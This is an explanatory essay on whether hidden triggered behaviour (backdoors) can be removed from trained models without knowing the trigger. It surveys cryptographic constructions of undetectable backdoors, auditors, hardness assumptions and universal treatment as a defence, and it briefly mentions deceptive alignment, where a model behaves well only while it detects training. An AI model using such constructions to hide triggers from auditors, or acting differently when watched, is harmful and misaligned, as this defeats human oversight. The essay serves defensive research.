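# Theoretical limits on removing hidden triggered behavior from trained models without knowing the trigger

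## What it means to remove a hidden behavior without knowing its trigger

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that makes it behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger and normally on almost all others. The trigger can be a particular input or a feature that many inputs could carry. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first attack that planted a backdoor through training data to 2017. In that attack, Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch onto some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabeled those pictures. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen.

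An attacker can install a hidden behavior through the training data, but also by interfering with the random numbers used in training, editing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or tampering with the hardware. Some researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, in which ordinary training, with no attacker, produces a model that behaves well only while it detects that it is in training.

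A company that buys or downloads a classifier wants to use it safely, but usually doesn't know whether it has a trigger, let alone what the trigger is. Trigger-agnostic removal is any procedure that aims to eliminate the hidden behavior without knowing, or first finding, the trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program on backdoors from 2020, in which test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors (the program calls them "trojans"). The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), lists complete removal among the unsolved problems. The methods tried in the program reduce the threat, but a defender who has applied them cannot be certain that the model is clean.

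Perhaps nobody has found the right method yet, or perhaps none exists, at least for some backdoors and some defenders. Experiments alone cannot show which is true, so researchers have also drawn on cryptography, learning theory and research on malicious circuits in chips.

### A bank, a classifier and a rare disagreement

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the threat with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a fictional company, Snoogle. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or deny the loan. The bank tests it on past applications that Snoogle never saw and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder turn an ordinary input into a triggered one. It sells a "profile-cleaning" service that uses the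 key to guarantee any customer's approval by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

A small change to any application can make it trigger the hidden behavior, but only a vanishingly small share of the applications customers would write on their own trigger it.

To state this exactly, treat the model as a function *f* that assigns an output to each input. Ordinary inputs follow a distribution *D*, which here describes the applications the bank can expect to receive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a backdoored function *g* by comparison with a clean function *f*. For an input *x* drawn from *D*, and for a trigger *t*,

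Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε, but *g*(*t*) ≠ *f*(*t*).

The two functions disagree on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs, and they certainly disagree at the trigger.

However, the bank never sees the clean model *f*, and Snoogle may never have trained one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a backdoor without reference to a clean model. Many different functions reach good accuracy on any realistic task, and the paper defines a backdoor as any procedure that picks one of those functions adversarially.

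What "removal" means depends on the definition chosen. If a clean *f* exists, removal could mean restoring its answer at the trigger. If there are many accurate functions and none is the clean one, removal has to mean replacing the function the attacker chose with one the attacker did not influence. A bank that achieves this may still turn down a creditworthy customer, since no accurate classifier is perfect, but not because Snoogle wanted it to. Much of the apparent conflict between positive and negative results in this field arises because they are about different versions of the goal.

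### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

People say "defending against backdoors" for at least four kinds of work.

| Task | What the defender works from | What the defender must produce | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static detection | The model, with no particular input in view | A verdict on the model | Decide whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor |
| Trigger recovery | The model | The trigger, or a way to make triggered inputs | Work out which edits force an approval |
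| Runtime flagging | The model and one input that has just arrived | A verdict on that input | Decide whether this application is exploiting a backdoor |
| Removal | The model | A clean model, or a clean answer for one input | Make the profile-cleaning service stop working |

Suppose static detection succeeds, and an engineer at the bank finds a block of code that does not belong in a loan classifier. The bank can now refuse delivery, which may be all it wants, but it still does not know which applications get special treatment. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) reports that with one of the 2022 constructions, someone who reads the code might notice the backdoor but would still be unable to reverse-engineer it. The engineer can delete a separate block of code. If the hidden behavior runs through the same weights that assess income and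 debt, however, deleting it damages the classifier. Reese and colleagues regard removing such behavior without damage as an unsolved problem, even after a defender has discovered the backdoor.

Static detection also has a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that a detector designed without knowledge of how the adversary operates cannot work universally, unless the alphabet (the set of possible values) is very small. A detector therefore has to assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. Detectors can still work well against particular attacks, and Pichler and colleagues note that some do.

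Recovering a trigger does not show that it is the only one or that someone planted it. Say the bank discovers that any request ending in 37 cents goes through. It can block such requests, or train the classifier further on corrected examples. But Snoogle may have planted other triggers, and the IARPA test teams put as many as four into a single model. The discovery also doesn't prove that Snoogle cheated, because the 37-cent rule could be an accident of the training data. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models often learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these much like a planted trigger.

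At runtime, the bank receives triggered inputs, which it didn't have before, because a customer who uses the cleaning service has to submit the altered application. The bank might run each application a second time with the amount shifted by a few dollars and send it to a human if the decision flips. This would also catch some honest borderline cases, but it might catch Snoogle's customers without the bank having to determine whether the classifier has a backdoor. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests this possibility: a defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell when an input is triggering one. However, the check doesn't remove the backdoor, so any branch of the bank that runs the classifier without the check is exposed.

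Finally, removal can succeed even when the bank has managed none of the other tasks. Suppose the bank rounds every requested amount to the nearest hundred dollars before the classifier sees it. If Snoogle's key works only through the last digits, the cleaning service stops working, even though the bank never found out whether there was a hidden behavior to remove. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a defense of this type, which overwrites the part of every input where the trigger would have to sit. This requires knowing where that part is. If Snoogle had hidden the signal in the spelling of the street address, rounding the amount would have done nothing. For some kinds of task, removal is possible without knowing where the trigger is.

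Engineers define the categories differently, which adds to the confusion. Reese and colleagues use "mitigation" for three families of method: rejecting suspicious inputs, purifying inputs, and correcting the model. In the bank example, these correspond to running the classifier again with a shifted amount, rounding, and changing the classifier's weights. Only the last removes the behavior from the model, so a reported success at "mitigation" may leave the backdoor in the stored model.

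### Why testing does not find the trigger

The bank could test the classifier on *n* randomly drawn applications and look for unusual behavior. If a share *p* of ordinary applications carries the trigger, the chance that none of the *n* applications carries it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

If a trigger is present in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, then *pn* is 3 for 30,000 tests, and the chance that they all miss the trigger is about *e*^(−3), or 5%. A bank that wants a lower risk can run 138,000 tests, which reduces that chance to about one in a million, so testing looks feasible for a trigger this common.

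Even if the bank tests a triggered input, it may not notice. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, 30,000 tests yield about 3,000 wrong answers, and the trigger causes perhaps three of them. The bank cannot tell those three from the rest unless it already has some idea what to look for. The IARPA program had a similar problem, as its detectors kept raising false alarms about models that were just making ordinary mistakes.

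Now suppose the trigger covers 1 in 2¹²⁸ inputs, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A trillion random tests would have roughly a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of hitting it. At a billion tests per second, the bank would need around 10²² years before a hit became likely. Snoogle can make the share this small with very little effort. In the simplest construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, each bit Snoogle adds to the secret halves the chance that a given input sets off the backdoor, which doubles the number of tests the bank needs.

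Random testing is a crude way to search. A defender who can read the weights can start from an ordinary input and use the model's sensitivity to small changes to move toward inputs that change its decision. This family of methods, called trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful approach to detection in the IARPA program. A colored patch on a road sign can be easy to find this way even if it is very rare in photographs, because something close to the right patch already shifts the output a little. The search depends on these partial effects. It also assumes, as Reese and colleagues note, that the trigger is small and consistent across inputs. A trigger that works like a password has no partial effects, because a guess with one wrong character does no better than any other wrong guess.

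The same arithmetic applies after removal. Suppose the bank runs a cleaning procedure on the classifier, tests the result, and finds nothing wrong. It found nothing wrong before the cleaning either. Because the trigger is so rare, random testing cannot show that a removal method worked. The evidence has to come from an argument about the method itself, which is the main reason theorems matter in a subject that otherwise relies on experiments.

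### The baseline that removal has to beat

Training a new model from scratch always removes the hidden behavior in principle. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues observe that a defender with enough samples from the true distribution can ignore the suspect model and train a new one. If the bank has records of a few million old loans and knows which customers repaid, it can discard Snoogle's classifier, along with any trigger Snoogle planted, and train its own.

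A removal procedure is therefore interesting only if it takes far fewer resources than training from scratch. Without this condition, the question would be trivial. The bank hired Snoogle because it lacked the staff or computing power to train the model itself, so it couldn't use a cleaning method that required as much of both.

Many defenders have the resources to check a model but not to build one. Estimating a model's accuracy to within a margin ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labeled examples, however complicated the model is. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 examples, up to a constant factor. The number of examples needed to learn a model, however, grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a family of functions is.

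Removing a hidden behavior can also reduce a model's accuracy. In one IARPA trial on image classifiers, a simple method that prunes weights left the attack working on 24% of triggered inputs and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. An owner whose model was clean all along would have badly damaged it for no benefit. A more elaborate method from the research institute SRI, which corrects a network's internal signals as it runs, left the attack working on only 7% of triggered inputs, with 98% accuracy on clean models. But SRI's team had trained the method on 288 other classifiers, half of them with known patch triggers, which gave it a good deal of information about the kind of attack to expect. Anyone able to assemble 288 classifiers could presumably train one clean one, so the method saves work only if the same collection is used to clean many suspect models.

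Clean retraining, the baseline, protects the bank only if it can trust the data, the training code and the source of random numbers. Reese and colleagues warn that a model trained in-house can also pick up a backdoor, because modern systems learn from more data than anyone can vet and some of it comes from the open internet. This may be a minor worry for a loan classifier built on the bank's own records, but it is a serious one for a large language model, where retraining is also most expensive.

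### What the proofs borrow from cryptography

The impossibility results rest on a few ideas that cryptographers developed for other purposes. The secret that would normally protect honest parties from an adversary instead protects Snoogle, and the bank takes the adversary's role.

Cryptographers limit only that party's running time. They call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter *n*, a number that sets how large the secrets are. For *n* = 128, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs about two million, while one that tries all 2ⁿ possibilities needs 3.4 × 10³⁸, the number from the testing example. Doubling *n* multiplies the first algorithm's steps by eight and squares the second's. The efficient algorithm may also make random choices and use any strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

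Computational indistinguishability builds on this. Suppose an auditor receives a classifier that came either from honest training or from Snoogle's backdoored training, and must say which. Write *A* for the auditor's procedure and let the output 1 stand for "backdoored". The auditor's advantage is

| Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1] |.

An auditor who always reports a backdoor, or who guesses at random, has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if the two sources of models are computationally indistinguishable, which means that every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of *n* (1/*n*, 1/*n*² and so on) as *n* grows. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for auditors who can only submit inputs and look at outputs, and white-box undetectable, a much stronger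 property, if it holds even for auditors who read all the weights and code. A backdoor is statistically undetectable when no test can reliably tell the models apart, however long it runs.

The definition covers every efficient test, including measuring accuracy, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must be almost exactly as accurate as an honestly trained one. It also rules out any efficient tool that finds triggers in Snoogle's classifiers but none in honest ones, because that tool would detect the backdoor. The definition is only about telling models apart, so it doesn't limit what the bank can achieve by changing the model.

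Building undetectable hidden behavior requires a task that is easy with a secret and infeasible without it. Such tasks can be built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but no known method for ordinary computers recovers the primes from a large enough product in a reasonable time. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to construct digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

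Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle a major open problem by showing that P ≠ NP. Theorems in this area therefore assume that a particular problem is hard, and conclude that no efficient test detects the backdoor. This premise is called a hardness assumption. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to convert any efficient auditor that catches the backdoor into an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. If the assumption holds, there is no such algorithm, so there can be no such auditor.

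Some assumptions are safer than others. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues distinguish generic assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, from concrete ones about a named problem. One of their concrete assumptions is that even quantum computers cannot feasibly solve certain problems about finding short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A new algorithm could disprove an assumption of this kind even if one-way functions still exist. The theorem that depends on it would then no longer apply, though the backdoor would not necessarily become easy to find.

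Even if the assumption holds, such a theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, and determining how long an auditor would need for one particular classifier of fixed size takes further work. The theorem also does not cover a bank that has more information than the model itself, such as a full record of how Snoogle trained it.

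## What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

An auditor can judge a model suspicious only by comparing it with the models that honest training would have produced. When Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectable backdoors in 2022, they therefore started from the training method that the client asked for. Their definition involves three algorithms:

- *Train* is the honest method. It takes labeled examples from the data distribution and returns a classifier *h*.
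- *Backdoor* is the attacker's substitute for *Train*. It takes examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a backdoor key.
- *Activate* takes an ordinary input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x′* that gets the opposite label. If the two labels are 1 and −1, this means *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

In the bank example, *Activate* is Snoogle's profile-cleaning service. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to *Train* if, for every data distribution, no efficient auditor can distinguish the classifiers that *Backdoor* returns from those that *Train* returns. Black-box undetectability requires this only for auditors limited to querying the classifier.

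The choice of *Train* matters because the altered model has to look like the honest models *Train* returns. An added component stands out if those models are always small and regular, but not if they are tangled. A theorem about one training method therefore doesn't establish the same result for another.

The definition also affects research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust ones. The bank therefore could not certify a delivered classifier as robust by examining it.

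### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training method has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The attacker doesn't need the training data and can start from any finished classifier.

The backdoor's trigger can be a digital signature. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is invalid, as it is for almost every input submitted by chance, the classifier returns its normal output. If the signature is valid, it returns the output the attacker wants. Only the attacker has the signing key, so only the attacker can alter an input to trigger the backdoor.

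To detect this backdoor through queries, the bank would have to submit an application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Any such application contains a valid signature, so an efficient way to find one would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. A secure signature scheme rules that out, even for someone who has the signature-checking code. The guarantee is therefore somewhat stronger than black-box undetectability, because even an engineer with the complete code cannot find an application on which the two classifiers differ.

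The engineer may well find the checking routine, though, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They showed that a shallow neural network can check certain lattice-based signatures, which would make the routine look more like ordinary layers, but they could not prove that an auditor would overlook it. The routine contains the public key for recognizing valid signatures, so if the engineer finds it, the bank could delete the routine, or keep it and use the key to flag every triggered application.

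Even a supply of triggered inputs would not help the bank make new ones. Suppose an informant gives the bank hundreds of triggered applications and can obtain a triggered version of any application the bank picks. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if this help improves an outsider's chance of producing a new triggered input by at most a negligible amount. They measure the improvement rather than the chance itself because many classifiers have natural adversarial examples that an outsider could find without help. The signature backdoor is non-replicable because a forger who has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. The bank could block the triggered applications it has seen, but it could not use them to generate more, for instance as training data to make the classifier resist the trigger.

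The theorem requires inputs with enough room for a signature. The last two digits of a loan amount can take 100 values, which is less than seven bits, while commonly used signatures are hundreds of bits long. A photograph has enough room in its hundreds of thousands of pixel values, but a short loan form may not have enough in the fields that a customer can change without attracting notice.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

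For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability. One of them uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer, and the training algorithm draws that layer's weights at random and never changes them. It learns only how to combine the results:

*h*(*x*) = sign( *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*x*) + … ), where *φ*ᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)).

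Here ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the numbers in the input, each multiplied by its random weight from the list *g*ᵢ, and *b*ᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the *w*'s. An honest trainer draws the random weights from the standard bell curve.

A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution with a secret direction. Seen from any other direction, the weights follow the bell curve. Along the secret direction they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, and researchers call such distributions "Gaussian pancakes". The key is a list of numbers that points along this direction. Adding it to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign, since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*. When all the features change sign, their weighted sum does too, and the classifier's decision flips. (The proof assumes that the original input did not lie extremely close to the decision boundary.)

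The proof of undetectability is a reduction. Suppose an auditor could tell Snoogle's classifiers from honest ones. Then anyone could find out whether a batch of random numbers came from the bell curve or the pancakes by using the numbers as the first layer, running the rest of the training honestly and giving the result to the auditor. Bruna, Regev and colleagues showed in 2021 that distinguishing these two distributions is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. The theorem therefore assumes that at least one of two standard problems about such vectors is hard for quantum computers.

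Under this assumption, an auditor gains nothing from having all the weights and training data, because Snoogle used the agreed data and algorithm and tampered only with the random number generator. Even a cryptographic proof that Snoogle had trained the classifier as agreed would not help the bank unless it also covered the random numbers.

Spectral defenses look for a direction in which a model's internal signals or weights vary more than they should. Backdoors planted through training data often leave such a trace, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning is probably not undetectable in their sense. The pancakes leave almost no trace because their layers lie so close together that the overall spread along the secret direction is nearly the same as in any other. Only someone who already knows that direction can see the layers. By the reduction, any spectral test that detected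 them would also solve the lattice problem.

Some evidence that these backdoors are undetectable doesn't depend on lattice problems being hard. Earlier work proved that algorithms that rely on statistical averages need more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as a sign that spectral methods and several other families of methods would fail to detect the backdoors. This evidence would still hold if someone found an efficient algorithm for lattice problems, but it covers only those families, not every efficient test.

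Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. *Activate* adds the same key to every input, so *x′* = *x* + key. If the bank gets both the original and cleaned versions of one application, it can subtract one from the other to find the key, then trigger the backdoor on any application. Audits would not find Snoogle's backdoor, but a single customer could expose the key by letting the bank see both versions. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

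A more basic weakness is that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for the Fourier-feature network that are stronger than the ones the key produces. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) pointed this out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The same attack must work on honestly trained networks of this kind, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. So the theorem proves that the tampering is undetectable, but not that it gives whoever planted the backdoor any power that others lack. Removing the key's effect would still leave a classifier that outsiders could fool.

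The other network in the 2022 paper has one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass positive signals on and block negative ones. In the backdoored version, the random weights vary slightly more than normal along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's numbers. Detecting this is a version of sparse PCA, and the proof assumes it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other, in an otherwise random graph. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for Fourier features, because an auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

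Neither theorem applies to most of modern machine learning. Developers usually start from random weights and then adjust every layer, while these methods never change the hidden layer's initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the constructions as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to a wider class of networks, including language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its workings cannot be efficiently understood. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered using it to hide the signature check, but concluded that its guarantees alone were not strong enough. An obfuscated component is hard to understand, but its presence may be obvious. In the 2024 construction, the honest models also contain obfuscated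 components, so the presence of such components does not reveal a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues object that such honest models are contrived and that the method is far too inefficient for practical use. A bank could also refuse a network full of obfuscated circuits.

### Networks that even an unlimited auditor cannot tell apart

An auditor with unlimited time would be able to distinguish the backdoored models in the 2022 constructions from honestly trained ones. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for a class of deep networks, the two differ so little that even such an auditor could hardly tell them apart.

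The theorem covers networks whose first layer is a random matrix that turns *n* input numbers into a much smaller number *m* of outputs. Training leaves this layer unchanged but can alter the later layers freely, as long as they are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink the differences between signals too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

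A matrix that compresses its input this strongly must map some different inputs to almost the same output. There are 2ⁿ ways to add or subtract 1 at each of an input's *n* positions, and some of these patterns barely change the *m* outputs. Honestly generated matrices of this type nearly always have such patterns, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Snoogle picks a pattern and a matrix together, so it knows one such pattern for its matrix, and that pattern is the key.

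The number of these patterns varies a little from matrix to matrix, and Snoogle's procedure is slightly more likely to produce matrices that have more of them. If every matrix had the same number, Snoogle's matrices would follow exactly the honest distribution. The rest of the training is the same, so this slight bias is the only difference between Snoogle's networks and honest ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference with total variation distance. If *P* and *Q* are the probability densities of the honest and the altered networks, the distance is

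*d* = ½ ∫ |*P*(*M*) − *Q*(*M*)| d*M*,

where *M* runs over complete descriptions of a network, including every weight. The distance equals the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. An auditor who receives a single network, with even odds of either kind, guesses correctly with a probability of at most ½ + *d*/2.

In the theorem, *d* is at most about √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed its input by a factor of 10,000, the distance would be around 0.01, and the best possible auditor would be right about 50.5% of the time. The bound can't be improved much, because Bogdanov and colleagues also found an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage over guessing. The advantage vanishes as the compression grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. A bank usually buys one network, but an auditor who received many, each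 with its own key, could pool the faint evidence from all of them. At a distance of 0.01, this would take thousands of networks.

The key does something different from the keys of 2022. It does not flip a label. Adding it to an input *x* changes every number in the input and yet leaves the output almost where it was:

*M*(*x* + key) ≈ *M*(*x*).

Here a large change to the input causes an unusually small change in the output, the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change causes a large one. Snoogle could alter every entry in a loan application that the bank had approved and get nearly the same score, but it could not use this to turn a refusal into an approval. The danger is greater in a system that compares inputs, such as face recognition, because it would match two images that should count as different.

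The second half of the theorem is that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no outsider can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as those of the pairs Snoogle can make at will. This half requires the condition on the later layers, which excludes most ordinary classifiers. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories has to compress its signals again at the end, and anyone can find two different pictures of a shoe that both get the label "shoe". The theorem fits networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar inputs near each other.

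Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing. When they used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot, the new embedding was much closer to the original than that of another random boot. A simple classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy. But the network's first layer turned 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size. They left precise estimates for particular networks to future work.

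They also tested how well outsiders could find such a pattern in a single random layer with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs. The planted pattern moved the outputs by less than a billionth, while the best patterns that three search algorithms found moved them by 0.03 or more. The theorem guarantees less than these figures suggest, because when the cancellation is this extreme, the altered matrices are no longer statistically close to honest ones, and a test with enough computing time could tell them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test could, but they haven't proved it.

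Because the honest and altered networks have nearly identical distributions, any property of the honest networks must hold for the altered ones almost as often, even if nobody can measure it efficiently. Computational undetectability alone does not guarantee this. The hidden weakness is one such property, so an honestly trained network of this type has the same kind of near-collisions as Snoogle's. The only difference is that Snoogle knows how to find the ones in its network.

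The network already resembles an honestly trained one, so the bank could not fix it by making the resemblance closer. The bank would have to make Snoogle's key useless, for example by drawing a new first layer with its own random numbers and retraining the later layers. The new network would have near-collisions too, but nobody would hold a key to them. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such a key could also serve a benign purpose, because a developer could keep it and later reveal it to prove who trained the network, since nobody else could have found it.

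In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues extended the 2022 approach to modern image classifiers. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the resulting backdoors are undetectable.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

All of these theorems except the statistical half of the 2026 result depend on a hardness assumption, and in the fall of 2026 AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems. If an assumption failed, the effect would differ from one backdoor to another.

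| Backdoor | Assumption | What would fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | One-way functions exist | Outsiders could forge signatures, so they could find and copy triggered inputs |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | Short-vector problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, even for quantum computers | The proof that no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor |
| One-layer random ReLU network (2022) | Planted cliques are hard to find | The proof that no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor |
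| Compressing first layer (2026) | Short-vector problems on arbitrary lattices are hard | The proof that only the trainer can produce near-collisions |

The most famous casualty was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for a formula with *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed positive number. As Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time

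2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))),

apart from a polynomial factor. This grows more slowly than any exponential function of the form 2^(*cn*), but only barely. If one ignores the constant factor in the exponent and uses base-2 logarithms, the exponent doesn't fall to half of *n* until *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

One-way functions require much less hardness than the Exponential Time Hypothesis asserted. They require only that no polynomial-time algorithm inverts them on more than a negligible share of inputs, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. A proof that P = NP would rule out one-way functions, but refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P = NP. The signature theorem also never relied on the hypothesis.

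The new algorithm doesn't give a faster attack on a typical one-way function. An attacker can always rewrite the task of inverting a function as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs extra variables for the steps of the computation. For a function that scrambles a 128-bit secret in 10,000 logical steps, the formula would have around 10,000 variables. Even if an algorithm reduced the exponent to a tenth of that number, it would take 2^1,000 steps, while trying every possible secret takes 2^128. Fortnow makes the same point about other problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, where the algorithm doesn't help because the translation into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

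The planted clique assumption lost some indirect support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that finding cliques in arbitrary networks takes a long time. That conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true, and it never covered random networks, which are the ones that matter for the ReLU backdoor. Planted clique was already the weakest of the assumptions, since exhaustive search finds a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

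On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This doesn't contradict the lattice assumption behind the backdoor theorems, which is only that no efficient algorithm works on all lattices. The new algorithm exploits the algebraic structure of particular lattices, which engineers use because they allow shorter cryptographic keys, while the backdoor theorems rest on unstructured lattices.

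The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, drew this distinction in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems of either type. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which the panel regards as meaningful evidence for their security. Similarly, just before the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he expected cryptographers to fall back on the unstructured problems, which were "apparently still standing".

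The evidence that unstructured lattice problems are hard did weaken slightly that fall. Much of lattice cryptography depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of detecting a hidden pattern in many slightly wrong linear equations. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves some unstructured versions in time 2^(Θ(*n* / ln ln *n*)). For *n* = 1,000, ln ln *n* is slightly less than 2, so the algorithm roughly halves the exponent, again ignoring constant factors. That matters a great deal to engineers choosing key sizes, but the backdoor theorems require only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

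A future algorithm could still break the unstructured problems, which might give an auditor a working test for the Fourier-feature network. It would not help the auditor with the deep networks of 2026, because the altered and honest networks would remain as close as before. It might instead let outsiders produce the near-collisions that only Snoogle can produce now, both in honest networks and in Snoogle's.

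## Whether an undetectable backdoor must also be unremovable

If no efficient auditor can detect Snoogle's backdoor, it seems to follow that the bank cannot remove it either. Written out, the argument is:

1. No efficient procedure can tell Snoogle's classifiers from honestly trained ones.
2. A procedure that removes backdoors must treat a backdoored classifier differently from an honest one.
3. Anyone with such a procedure could run it on a classifier, look at what it did, and so find out whether there was a backdoor.
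4. That would contradict the starting point, so no efficient procedure removes Snoogle's backdoor.

It is true that a remover which treats the two kinds of classifier differently doubles as a detector. Suppose a vendor offers the bank a tool *R* that returns every honest classifier unchanged and repairs every backdoored one. The bank could run the tool on a classifier *h* and compare the file it put in with the file it got back:

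*A*(*h*) = 1 if *R*(*h*) ≠ *h*, and 0 otherwise.

This auditor is efficient if the tool is. It outputs 1 for every backdoored classifier and never for an honestly trained one, so its advantage is 1. White-box undetectability allows only a negligible advantage, so the vendor's tool cannot exist if Snoogle's backdoor is white-box undetectable.

The same reasoning covers tools that change honest classifiers a little and backdoored ones a lot. Let *T* be any efficient test that compares a classifier before and after the treatment. If *h* comes from honest training and *h̃* from Snoogle, then

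| Pr[*T*(*h̃*, *R*(*h̃*)) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*, *R*(*h*)) = 1] |

must be negligible, because running *R* and then *T* is itself an efficient audit. If the treatment costs honest classifiers two points of accuracy, it costs Snoogle's classifiers about two points as well.

A remover does not have to treat honest and backdoored classifiers differently. A dairy pasteurizes all its milk without testing which bottles contain bacteria, and the bank could apply one treatment to every classifier it buys. As far as the bank could measure, the treatment would change honest and backdoored classifiers in the same way. It might also make Snoogle's key useless, and *T* could not detect that effect because only Snoogle has the key. White-box undetectability therefore rules out selective removal but leaves universal treatment open. This is an inference from the definitions and needs no further hardness assumption.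 Goldwasser and colleagues drew a similar practical lesson from their theorems and called for research on neutralizing backdoors without detecting them.

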